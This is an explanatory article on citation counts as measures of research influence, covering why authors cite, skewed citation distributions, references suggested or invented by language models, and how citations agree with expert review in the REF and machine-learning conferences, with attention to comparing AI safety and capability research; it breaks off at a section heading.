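# Citation counts as a measure of research influence, and how AI safety work compares with capability work

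## What a citation count is and what it is used to show

A citation count is the number of later documents in a given database that list a paper among their references. Universities, funders and historians of science have used citation counts since the 1960s to judge which papers, journals and institutions matter most. More recently, analysts have used them to rank the companies that build AI systems and to compare research on making those systems safe with research on making them more capable. The count only records references between documents, but people usually want to know how much influence the research has had, meaning the difference it makes to what others later think, study or build.

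### From a reference to a count

Nearly every research paper ends with a list of the works its authors drew on. If a 2024 paper lists a 2020 paper, the 2024 paper contains a reference and the 2020 paper gains a citation. The 2020 paper itself does not show its readers who has cited it since. To find out, someone has to go through the reference lists of later papers and file each entry under the work it cites, which produces a citation index.

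In *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955), the information scientist Eugene Garfield proposed a citation index for the whole scientific literature. He modeled it on Shepard's Citations, a legal publication that since 1873 had listed, under each American court case, the later decisions and articles that referred to it. Garfield said he worried that scientists kept relying on fraudulent or obsolete data because they had never seen the criticisms. With an index, they could look up a paper and find who had disputed it. A citation count alone doesn't distinguish criticism from praise.

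Garfield tried the idea by hand on the physiologist Hans Selye's famous article about the body's response to stress. He checked the bibliographies of more than 500 articles that one journal had published over five years, and 23 of them listed Selye. He took this as evidence of strong influence, and suggested that historians could use such lists to measure a work's "impact factor" (which later came to mean the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles). But he noticed that many of the references were too general to help a reader, and that several of the articles listed Selye without mentioning him in the text.

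The Science Citation Index followed in 1964. Looking back, Garfield (2007), in *The Evolution of the Science Citation Index Search Engine*, remarked that its use for measuring scientists had often overshadowed its main purpose, which was searching. Five databases now supply most of the counts that people quote:

- Google Scholar, a free search engine, sends automated crawlers across the web and, by Google Scholar's own description, takes in theses, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and technical reports as well as peer-reviewed papers.
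- Semantic Scholar comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation, whose *Librarian Resources* page gives its size as more than 200 million papers.
- OpenAlex is a free and open catalogue that merges records from publishers, preprint servers and repositories; OpenAlex (2026) put its holdings at 477 million works, a total that includes datasets and software.
- Scopus, a subscription database owned by the publisher Elsevier, stores articles together with their reference lists.
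- Web of Science, which belongs to the company Clarivate, is the electronic descendant of Garfield's index.

Each of these databases covers different documents, and one paper can have five different citation counts on the same day, so a count means little unless its database is named.

The idea that reference lists carry information about influence comes largely from the sociology of science. Robert K. Merton (1988), in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, described publication as an exchange in which scientists give their findings away and the people who use them acknowledge the debt. A reference helps the reader find the source and also gives the source's author what Merton called a "pellet of peer recognition". If authors consistently acknowledge these debts, counting references measures how many they owe. But Merton noted that a reference gives the same recognition even when the citing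 author rejects the earlier claim. He also noted that some ideas become so familiar that people stop naming their source, which he called obliteration by incorporation. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, gives the example of the Nash equilibrium, which writers can invoke by name without citing anything Nash wrote.

### Influence, quality, attention and use

In everyday talk, people conflate several things when they call a paper "important". Quality is how sound and original the work is. Attention is how many people notice it, and popularity is how many favour it or work on the same topic. Practical use is whether anyone uses it in a laboratory or a product. A paper can have a lot of one and little of another.

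The standard example is a 1951 paper by the biochemist Oliver Lowry and three colleagues, which describes a way to measure protein in a solution. According to Kresge, Simoni and Hill (2005), in *The Most Highly Cited Paper in Publishing History*, it had 275,669 citations by January 2004, more than any other paper in science. Yet Lowry wrote that there was "almost nothing original in the paper", in a letter reprinted in Garfield's *Citation Frequency as a Measure of Research Activity and Performance* (1973). The paper was enormously useful in practice because its method was slightly better or easier than its rivals and nearly every biochemist needs to measure protein.

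Other scientists were using Lowry's method before he published it, so they had no paper to cite. Lowry gave the details to anyone who asked. One of those who did, Earl Sutherland, grew tired of referring to "an unpublished method of Lowry" and pressed him to write it up.

Garfield said of the Lowry case that no reasonable person would rank a protein test above Einstein's unified field theory because it had more citations. He thought the figures showed that far more scientists were concerned with measuring protein than with field theory. Such differences in topic popularity also matter when comparing a paper on AI safety with one from an area of computer science with fewer researchers.

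A paper can also fail to cite an important influence. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA did not cite the 1944 work on bacterial DNA by Oswald Avery and his colleagues, although Garfield regards that work as a key link in the discovery's history, and Watson later said he regretted the omission.

Guides to the subject sometimes shift from one of these ideas to the next. Within a few lines, Örebro University's introduction to citation analysis moves from the attention that research receives to its influence on later research, and then to attention as a usual sign of quality. Maastricht University Library's *Citations and citation databases* warns against using raw counts as a direct measure of impact or influence. Such shifts are hard to guard against because, as Traag argues, the quality of research is unobservable. Citation counts can therefore be checked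 only against other fallible signs of quality, such as reviewers' opinions.

### Why the average misleads

Citations follow a skewed distribution, in which a few papers receive most of the citations and the mean is far above the count for a typical paper. Suppose a research group has published nine papers, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 13 citations. The mean is 5, and the median, or middle value, is 4. The group then publishes a tenth paper, which receives 955 citations. This raises the mean to 100 but the median only to 5. Saying that the group "averages 100 citations per paper" would be misleading, since nine of the ten papers have 13 citations or fewer.

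Real citation counts follow a similar pattern. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) reports that, five years after publication, cited papers on computer systems had a mean of 55 citations and a median of 23. Three quarters of them had 53 or fewer, which is below the mean. Seven papers had more than 1,000, and one had 5,229. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) describes two journals whose articles had the same median, 8 citations, although one journal's mean was double the other's. The usual ranking by averages makes that journal look twice as good, even though a typical article in either is cited equally often.

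Skew on this scale arises partly because citations attract citations. Lowry described the process for laboratory methods: once enough people use one, others feel obliged to check their results with it. Search engines add to it. Google Scholar uses a work's citation count as an important part of its ranking, so papers with many citations appear first to the next person looking for something to cite. Authors' reputations help a little too. Merton reports a study of physicists by the sociologist Stephen Cole, which found that an author's existing repute somewhat speeds the spread of new work, even between papers of similar quality. (Cole judged quality by later citations, which is the very substitution in question here.)

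When many influences multiply one another, the outcome tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. Traag reviews several decades of attempts to fit citation data and concludes that the lognormal is the most reasonable description. One of the studies he covers, by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year and found that a lognormal with a variance parameter σ² of about 1.3 fitted the results well. Dividing by the average makes the mean of that distribution 1. Its median is e^(−σ²/2), or about 0.52, and a paper with the average number of citations for its field and year has more than roughly 72% of the others.

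A single outlier can greatly distort a comparison between companies. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared AI companies by publications, citations and other measures, starting from a list of the top 25. They had to drop two companies that had made the list because of a single outlier.

### Safety work and capability work

Safety work is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes trying to understand what goes on inside a trained model and testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Capability work is research meant to make AI systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply. An obvious example is the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's large language models.

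Many papers are both safety and capability work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) state that there is no clear boundary between the two. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, which is what customers pay for. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 31 were about improving human feedback, the largest group by a clear margin. Cottier and colleagues list instruction tuning among the innovations behind the largest language models, and credit it to an OpenAI paper on training with human feedback. The same line of research can therefore add to the total for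 either safety or capability work, depending on how a study classifies it.

### Who uses the comparisons, and what they have to assume

Delaney and colleagues wrote their survey partly for funders, so that governments and philanthropists would not waste money duplicating what the companies already do. They counted papers rather than citations, but they chose those three companies partly because these are among the most cited in AI research. Policy analysts also use citation figures to decide which companies deserve their attention, and Cottier and colleagues explicitly offer theirs as a basis for policy discussions.

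An individual may use a citation record to defend a job. Garfield describes a university department that had to cut one member of staff. The man it chose presented his citation record to prove that he was as eminent as his colleagues. The record did not settle the matter, but it led the faculty to read everyone's publications and what other scientists had written about them, and they found that they had underestimated him. He eventually kept his post because of his teaching. A researcher choosing between AI laboratories can use the same kind of record to judge an employer. AI companies can also use well-cited safety papers to support a reputation for safe development, which Delaney and colleagues expect makes it easier to attract talented staff and customers.

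All these readers infer citation impact from a database count, influence from citation impact, and a claim about a field or a company from influence. To show that one laboratory's safety research has more influence than another's, for example, an analyst first looks up both laboratories' papers, and the totals depend on what the database holds. Cottier and colleagues found so few OpenAI works in OpenAlex that they identified and added 82 by hand.

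Citation totals can be compared fairly only after adjusting for the age and field of the papers, and the adjusted figure is called citation impact. Cottier and colleagues adjusted for age by counting each paper's citations from its year of publication and the three years after. Treating citation impact as influence assumes that authors mostly cite the work that changed what they did, and the articles that listed Selye and then never mentioned him are an early reason to doubt this. Cottier and colleagues also recorded which companies' innovations the developers of ten of the largest language models had adopted, a measure of use that does not depend on citations.

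The claim about the laboratory needs still more support. Its lead may come from one very highly cited paper, a crowded topic on which anyone's work would draw citations, or the laboratory's fame. In any of these cases, the total would not describe the laboratory's safety research as a whole. A funder who acts on the claim also assumes that paying for more of the same would produce more influence. Traag argues that acting on an indicator requires a view about causes, and that using an indicator can make it invalid. Once money or jobs depend on citations, people have a reason to seek citations for their own sake.

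## Why researchers cite: surveys of authors and studies of citing text

Sociologists disagree about whether authors mostly cite the research that changed what they did. On Merton's normative account they do, choosing references for merit and relevance and citing them to repay intellectual debts. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (Lin, van Eck and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the social constructivist account, which sociologists such as Bruno Latour developed in the late 1970s. On that account, an author cites authorities to persuade readers of a claim, whether or not the author learned anything from those authorities.

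If authors cite to acknowledge work that influenced them, most references should mark real influence, and a paper with ten times the citations should have influenced roughly ten times as many papers. If they cite to persuade readers, many references mark no influence, and most of these should go to famous papers, since citing an obscure expert does little to persuade. Counts would then exaggerate the influence of famous papers. But the references that mark no influence may instead go mainly to little-known papers, in which case counts understate how much more influential the famous ones are.

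For a long time the evidence was too weak to decide between these. In *What do citation counts measure?*, Bornmann and Daniel (2008) reviewed studies of citing behaviour and judged their results scarcely reliable, because the studies varied widely in design and were hard to replicate. They still saw evidence that authors' motives are consistent enough for citations to remain a reliable measure of impact. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) updated the review under the same title, covering 41 studies published between 2006 and 2018.

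### What authors say about their own references

In the largest survey, *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) emailed 63,049 authors of papers published in 2015 and asked each about two references in their own paper. About 15% finished the survey. In all, 9,380 authors rated 17,154 references on a five-point scale, from the paper would have been very similar without the reference to the reference motivated the entire project. Authors put 54% of the references in the bottom two grades, meaning they had affected at most a small part of the paper, such as a sentence in the discussion.

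These weak references went disproportionately to little-cited papers. A reference counted as a major influence if it shaped at least a core part of the citing paper, such as the choice of method. The chance of this was 6.2% when the cited paper had one citation, 15.6% when it had 1,000 and 20.6% when it had 10,000. The estimates compare references made by the same author and adjust for field and year of publication. At these rates, a paper with 1,000 citations has had a major influence on about 156 later papers, while 1,000 papers with one citation each have had a major influence on about 62 in total. So the persuasion account seems right that most references reflect little influence, but wrong about which papers receive them. Raw citation counts greatly overstate how many papers a famous work has changed, but they also understate how much more influence it has had than obscure work.

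There are two reasons for caution. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) also defines an influential reference as one that the citing authors call influential, but it warns that authors may feel obliged to say this of a popular or respected paper. That alone could make influence appear to rise with fame. The percentages also may not hold for AI, because the 15 fields that Teplitskiy and colleagues sampled include linguistics and electrical engineering but not computer science.

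The survey also suggests why references to famous papers are more meaningful. The more citations a paper had, the earlier authors tended to find it, and they rated the references they found early as more influential. They had discovered about 58% of their references before the project began or early in it. They knew the contents of these better and had more often heard of them from colleagues or at talks. Later on, they relied more on database searches, presumably to find support for choices they had already made. They gave their lowest quality ratings to references they discovered during peer review.

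The survey included an experiment in which a random 15% of the questionnaires showed the cited paper's citation count, and its rank within its field and year, before asking about its quality. Seeing this information lowered respondents' ratings of overall quality, significance, generalizability and novelty for papers in the bottom half of the ranking, but had no substantial effect on ratings of papers in the top half. Because the questionnaires that showed it were chosen at random, the information must have caused the drop. This is direct evidence for one step in the process by which citations attract citations, although the experiment measured opinions of papers and not decisions to cite them. The respondents had already cited these papers, and Teplitskiy and colleagues speculate that the effect is larger for people who are new to a paper.

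The surveyed authors reported that 7.3% of the references were self-citations. Teplitskiy and colleagues excluded these because Filippo Radicchi and colleagues had found that researchers judge their own papers much more favourably than other people's. In that study, *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016), scientists compared pairs of papers they had written or cited and chose the one that had influenced their own research more. A self-citation can reflect real influence, since most researchers build on their earlier work, but it is not evidence of influence on anyone else. Removing 7% of citations changes most comparisons only slightly, but the share of self-citations could be much higher for a large company whose researchers cite one another.

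### What the citing text shows

Surveys depend on authors' memory and candour. Other researchers look instead at where a paper comes up in the citing text, how often, and in what tone. Lin and colleagues took 883 articles published in 2000 that had each gathered at least 1,000 citations, and found the full text of 220,335 papers that cited them up to 2016. They then tracked how the citations changed as the 883 articles aged:

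| Citations to the 883 articles | First citing years | Latest citing years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the opening third of the citing text | 36% | 56% |
| In the final third of the citing text | 37% | 19% |
| References that the text mentions more than once | 37% | 25% |
| Mentions that group the article with other references | 33% | 46% |

The citing papers also came to share fewer references with the articles they cited, which suggests that their topics were increasingly distant. Lin and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift from engaging with a paper to mentioning it as background. Henry Small had described the end point of this shift in 1978, when he found that chemists cited many highly cited papers as "concept symbols", or standard labels for an idea. A later example is Jorge Hirsch's paper proposing the h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers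 have at least h citations each. As the index became an ordinary tool, citations to the paper moved from results and discussion sections to introductions and methods sections.

I would not read the table as a pure effect of age, one might object, since all 883 articles date from the same year.

Citing habits changed in general between 2000 and 2016, and reference lists grew longer, which by itself would lead to more papers being cited in groups. Where a paper is cited in the text, and how often, are also imperfect signs of how much the research relied on it. A single mention in a methods section, like most mentions of Lowry's protein test, can matter more to the research than three mentions in an introduction.

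These results and the survey can both be right because the two studies made different comparisons. Lin and colleagues followed famous papers through time, without a comparison group of obscure ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared famous papers with obscure ones after adjusting for age. A famous paper can have more influence per citation than obscure papers of the same age and still have less than it did when it was new.

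For AI, the closest evidence comes from natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 63,944 citing passages in 1,746 conference papers from 2025. The model's labels agreed reasonably well with those of three human annotators (κ = 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It classified 60% of the citations as merely mentioning the cited work, 21% as using it for support and 19% as contrasting with it.

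The last category includes not only criticism but also any rival method that the new paper tries to beat, so outright negative citations must be rarer than 19%. Lin and colleagues used software that scores the emotional tone of words, and it rated less than 4% of the text in citing sentences as negative. Negative citations therefore inflate counts only modestly, and a paper that provokes a rebuttal has influenced at least the rebuttal's author.

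Citing a paper for the name of a dataset or model is probably a bigger issue in AI. Liu and colleagues found that works merely mentioned had about 670 citations, compared with 583 for works cited as support and 322 for works cited as a contrast. They describe the mentioned works as large, established papers, including ones that introduced benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). In this study, background references lean towards famous papers, as the persuasion account predicts. But the labels classify only the citing sentence, and an author who ran every experiment on a benchmark may still name it only in passing. The figures also don't separate datasets and models from other background references, so they show the direction of this effect but not its size.

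Semantic Scholar publishes a count of "influential" citations alongside the total. The count grew out of 2015 research by Marco Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues on separating important citations from incidental ones. Any method that relies on the citing text will still miss influences that the author does not make explicit.

### Influence that leaves no reference

All of these studies start from reference lists, so none of them can detect an idea that authors use without citing anyone. Authors first cite a paper to stand for an idea, which Small called a concept symbol, and later use the idea's name without citing the paper, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. To measure the missing citations for the h-index, one would have to search for papers that use the term and count those that don't cite Hirsch. This wouldn't work for an idea that no longer has a distinctive name.

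Absorption works against the other distortions, because it takes citations away from the papers whose ideas have spread furthest. Citations to an old paper may fall because its field has forgotten it or because the field has accepted it completely, and the count looks the same in both cases.

### References that language models choose

Authors increasingly get references from language models, which disproportionately suggest highly cited papers. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to suggest replacements from memory. About 64% of the suggested papers existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for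 year, venue, title length and number of authors, and when they used Semantic Scholar's count of influential citations.

In a larger test, the same group found this preference across scientific fields in 274,951 references that a later model, GPT-4o, generated for 10,000 papers (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*). The generated references also included fewer self-citations than the papers' own reference lists. Liu and colleagues tested six models, including the newer GPT-5.1, and found that they chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors chose for the same kind of passage. The models were also less critical. When a human author's sentence contrasted with the work it cited, the model's replacement supported its own cited work in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases.

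These are laboratory tests, and an author can reject a model's suggestions. But published reference lists show signs of the same preference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the genuine references in papers that also contained apparently invented ones. The genuine references went to more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in comparable papers did. If many of them came from models, the models are adding to the citation lead of papers that were already ahead.

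### Invented and planted references

Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to count invented references. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and attributed the rise in untraceable titles since the arrival of chatbots to language models. They subtracted the earlier rate because untraceable references are not new. For example, *GhostCite* (2026) describes a computer security paper from 2022 that cites a source that does not exist. By August 2025, the invented share was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly holds social science and law. That comes to about 147,000 invented references in these four collections in 2025.

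Some audits have produced far higher figures, and at least one of them was wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter later rechecked the same papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first audit had extracted references from PDF files, which garbled many genuine identifiers. Nine of the 13 fabrications combined details of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, so simple title checks can miss them.

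Computer science conferences show the same recent growth. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found no untraceable references at four high-performance computing conferences in 2021, but 38 in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 fabricated references in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that 2.3% of the papers at a 2026 conference had at least one fabricated reference. Shares of papers sound more alarming than shares of references because each paper has many references. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an estimate by Russinovich and colleagues that about 5% of papers at NeurIPS and the USENIX Security conference in 2025 had at least two likely fabrications.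 If each paper had 50 references and the affected ones had exactly two fabrications, 0.2% of all references would be fabricated, close to Zhao and colleagues' figures.

An invented reference usually adds nothing to a real paper's count, because the work it names doesn't exist. But İlter found two that each paired a real paper's arXiv identifier with false authors, and a database might credit references like these to the real paper. Overall, which real papers the models cite probably affects citation counts more than the references they invent.

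Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication but already appear as references in other papers. Google Scholar is also open to deliberate manipulation because it includes documents that no reviewer has checked. Someone can post a document whose only purpose is to cite certain papers, or sell that service to others. Twenty such documents would double the count of a paper with 20 citations but make almost no difference to one with 10,000.

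## Whether citations agree with expert judgement

Even when we know why authors cite papers, we still need to test whether the most-cited papers are the best or most influential. Researchers do this by treating the citation count as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. They compare it with a criterion, which is a separate judgement of the same papers, and see how closely the two agree. They also have to ask whether the criterion is trustworthy. A low correlation is no evidence against citations if the experts' scores are close to arbitrary. Experts may also have looked up the citation counts before scoring, in which case a high correlation is no evidence for citations.

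Most studies compare citation counts with peer review, because nothing else covers tens of thousands of papers. They could instead use Cottier and colleagues' record of which innovations the developers of large language models adopted, but it covers only a few famous techniques.

### What a rank correlation measures

Because citations are so skewed, these studies usually compare rankings. Suppose an expert ranks five papers A, B, C, D and E from best to worst, and they have 40, 90, 700, 3 and 12 citations. Ranked by citations, the order is C, B, A, E, D. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses the difference d between each paper's two ranks, where n is the number of papers:

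ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The differences here are 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and reversed rankings give −1. If C had 7,000 citations instead of 700, ρ would stay the same.

Even with a correlation of 0.5, citations can put many papers in the wrong order. In the example, the most-cited paper is only the expert's third choice, and citations misorder four of the ten possible pairs. If both measures follow bell curves once suitably rescaled, ρ = 0.5 means that the expert's preferred paper has more citations in about two pairs out of three. At ρ = 0.3 this falls to about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A larger sample makes the estimate of the correlation more precise, but citations will misplace individual papers just as often. With 5,000 papers, for example, a researcher can be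 confident that a measured correlation of 0.3 is right to within about 0.03.

### The British research assessments

The largest collections of expert scores come from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of academics grade the work that British universities submit. Panels give each paper from one star ("recognised nationally") to four stars ("world-leading") for originality, significance and rigour. The results determine how about £2 billion of funding is distributed each year.

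After the 2014 exercise, an independent review chaired by James Wilsdon examined whether metrics could replace the panels, and reported in *The Metric Tide* (2015). Its analysts compared the panels' scores for 149,670 outputs with 15 metrics and found only weak correlations, according to Wired-Gov's *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF*. The correlations were even weaker for recent work, which had less time to gather citations. Wilsdon's group concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant, expert judgement".

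Agreement between citations and expert judgement varies widely by field. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) reports that the review's main analysis, of about 25,000 articles from 2008, found an overall correlation of 0.2 for raw citation counts and 0.3 for counts adjusted for field. The correlation was 0.7 in clinical medicine, 0.6 in chemistry, physics and biology, and below 0.3 in most of the social sciences, arts and humanities. Some of these figures were not very reliable, because one was based on 15 articles and the analysis counted an article more than once if several universities had submitted it.

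Thelwall and colleagues repeated the test with provisional scores from the 2021 exercise, for 87,739 articles published between 2014 and 2018. They removed duplicates within each field and adjusted citations for field and year. The correlation between citations and scores was positive in all 34 fields, but ranged from 0.02 in the lowest field to 0.57 in chemistry. Mathematics had 0.35. Physics, biology and medicine were consistently near the top, the arts and humanities near the bottom, and engineering and the social sciences mostly in between. Restricting the sample to articles with at least five years of citations changed little.

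They also found no citation level above which every paper is excellent. There was no field in which the panel had given four stars to all of the 25 most-cited articles, although seven fields came close. In most fields, even an extremely highly cited article was likely to be rated below world-leading. Average quality rose roughly with the logarithm of citations, so going from 100 citations to 200 predicts about as much extra quality as going from 10 to 20. A paper with ten times the citations of another is probably better, but much less than ten times better.

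The correlations are modest partly because citations cover only part of what the panels grade. Thelwall and colleagues cite a 2019 overview by Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters for the view that citations reflect a paper's impact on science better than its other qualities. Citations may therefore undervalue papers whose main strength is rigour, originality or benefit to society.

The sample also lowers the correlations. Academics submit what they consider their best work, and the panels gave 84% of articles one of the top two grades. Ranking papers that are all fairly good is harder than separating good papers from bad ones, so citations might match expert judgement more closely over the whole literature.

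### From single papers to departments

In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, Traag and Waltman (2018) objected that Wilsdon's review had tested agreement on single papers, which was the wrong unit because the REF exists to assess universities. Errors on single papers can cancel out when averaged over a department. If the errors are independent, the average over 100 papers has a tenth of a single paper's error.

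They therefore compared the percentage of each department's papers that received four stars in the 2014 exercise with the percentage that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. They also compared the corresponding totals. The table gives the results for seven fields and the median change a department would see if citations replaced the panel.

| Field | Correlation of shares | Typical change in four-star share (percentage points) | Correlation of totals | Typical change in four-star total |
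| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | 0.89 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Physics | 0.86 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Clinical medicine | 0.86 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 23% |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 46% |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Sociology | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.86 | 26% |

In physics, using citations instead of peer review changes departments' results about as much as Traag and Waltman would expect if a second panel had graded the same papers. That comparison depends on their assumptions about how noisy panels are, since nobody has measured how often two REF panels would agree. Even in physics, some departments would see large changes. Oxford would have 22% fewer four-star papers by citations than by peer review, and Portsmouth would have 51% more.

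Citations agree with expert judgement much less in computer science, the field closest to AI, than in physics. Part of the reason may be that Web of Science, the source of the citation data, held only 61% of the computer science submissions, compared with 95% in physics. Even so, citation measures that work for physics departments may not work for AI laboratories.

The correlations between totals are high everywhere, but they mostly reflect size. A department with many papers has more highly cited papers and more four-star papers, whether or not citations track quality. In a simulation, Traag and Waltman multiplied two unrelated measures by the size of each department and got a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. A large AI laboratory will likewise score higher than a small one on almost any total.

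### Reviewers' scores and later citations in machine learning

Machine learning offers a more direct test, because its conferences score every submission before anyone can cite the published version. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. They revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with much the same outcome.

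The two committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.55, which limits how closely any other measure can agree with them. If the committees' errors are independent, even a perfect measure of the quality that both were trying to judge would correlate with one committee's scores at only √0.55, or about 0.74. A correlation of 0.5 between citations and reviewers' scores is therefore more impressive than it would be if the maximum were 1.

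Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations in Semantic Scholar and put them on a logarithmic scale. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.051, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

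Some of that contrast would arise even if reviewers were equally good at both, because accepting only high-scoring papers leaves little variation in their scores. Suppose scores and logged citations followed a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.30 over all submissions, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The measured 0.051 has a standard error of 0.049, which puts it about two standard errors below 0.15. Selection can therefore explain much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it.

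Answers to other questions on the review form correlated slightly better with citations. The correlation was 0.16 for whether reviewers thought an accepted paper might have a major impact, and 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations. If so, the best predictor on the form had little to do with the importance of the results. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

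A newer study appears to find closer agreement. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,317 submissions to NeurIPS, ICLR (another leading machine-learning conference) and a smaller medical imaging conference for *ReviewGuard*. They identified 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another outlet later published. They also trained a small language model to write reviews, which they call the Expert model, and then trained it further to give ratings that match later citations, which produced ReviewGuard. For the 1,000 most-cited of the 2,365 papers, they report these rank correlations:

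| Rater | What the rater saw | Raw citations | Citations ranked within area and year | Prestige of later venue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference reviewers | The submission | 0.492 | 0.461 | 0.358 |
| Expert model | Title, abstract and the start of the text | 0.681 | 0.648 | 0.521 |
| ReviewGuard | Title, abstract and the start of the text | 0.776 | 0.729 | 0.603 |

The other language models in the study's wider comparison saw only titles and abstracts. The human reviewers had more to read than any of the models, but nobody asked them to predict citations. They also scored the rejected version, while the citations went to a published version that the authors may have improved.

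The human correlation of 0.492 is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the same paper. Rasool and colleagues divided the 1,000 papers into tenths by citations. Reviewers gave the most-cited tenth an average rating of 5.32 and the least-cited tenth 5.06, and they rated the ninth tenth above the third. A correlation near 0.5 should produce a much clearer trend. ReviewGuard's own results are also hard to reconcile, since its correlation is 0.612 for all 2,365 papers but 0.79 for a random fifth of them, a gap far too large for chance. The top 1,000 were also selected by their later citations, which no editor could know in advance. Among the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, the human correlation was only 0.18. That is closer to what Cortes and Lawrence found, and I would put more weight on their figures.

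ReviewGuard's higher scores show that a paper's opening pages contain clues to its later citations. They don't show that the model judges quality better than people do, because its training rewarded predicting citations. In a blind comparison of 40 papers, human annotators rated its reviews slightly below the Expert model's for factual accuracy.

Some papers that ICLR reviewers scored low were later cited often. MMBench, a benchmark for models that handle images and text, averaged 5.25 out of 10 and was rejected, but later had 1,618 citations. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, which is about getting language models to ignore their safety training, averaged 4.75 and later had 1,037. Either the reviewers missed something, or the papers were useful without being what reviewers consider good research, as Lowry's protein test was.

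### When reviewers and citations share their mistakes

Citations and expert reviews can also agree because they share the same errors. Some REF panels received citation counts in 2014, and in 2021 eleven panels could consult citation data when their assessors disagreed. Traag and Waltman add that reviewers may know a paper's citation record even without formal access to it. A famous author or a fashionable topic could also both impress reviewers and attract citations.

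You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) offer a simple model of how far review scores can drift from the truth in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*. Reviewers check some claims properly and judge the rest by cheap signals, such as small benchmark gains or an appearance of technical depth. If T is a paper's true value, Δ the error in the cheap signals and q the share of claims that reviewers verify, the score is S = T + (1 − q)Δ. The correlation between score and truth is then

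1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true values. With r = 4, reviewers who verify half the claims reach a correlation of 0.71, and those who verify a tenth reach 0.49. These are illustrative values, not measurements. You and colleagues count cascades of citations among the cheap signals. If citations carry the same error Δ as the scores, the two will agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the truth.

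Language models raise the same problem. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, note that several models' scores agree with REF experts' rankings more closely than citation indicators do, even when the models are given only titles and abstracts. But the models may give higher scores partly for complicated prose. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, the number of words per sentence in the abstract correlated at 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and at 0.15 with expert scores. A measure can therefore agree fairly well with experts and still depend on features unrelated to quality.

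### The dispute over using metrics

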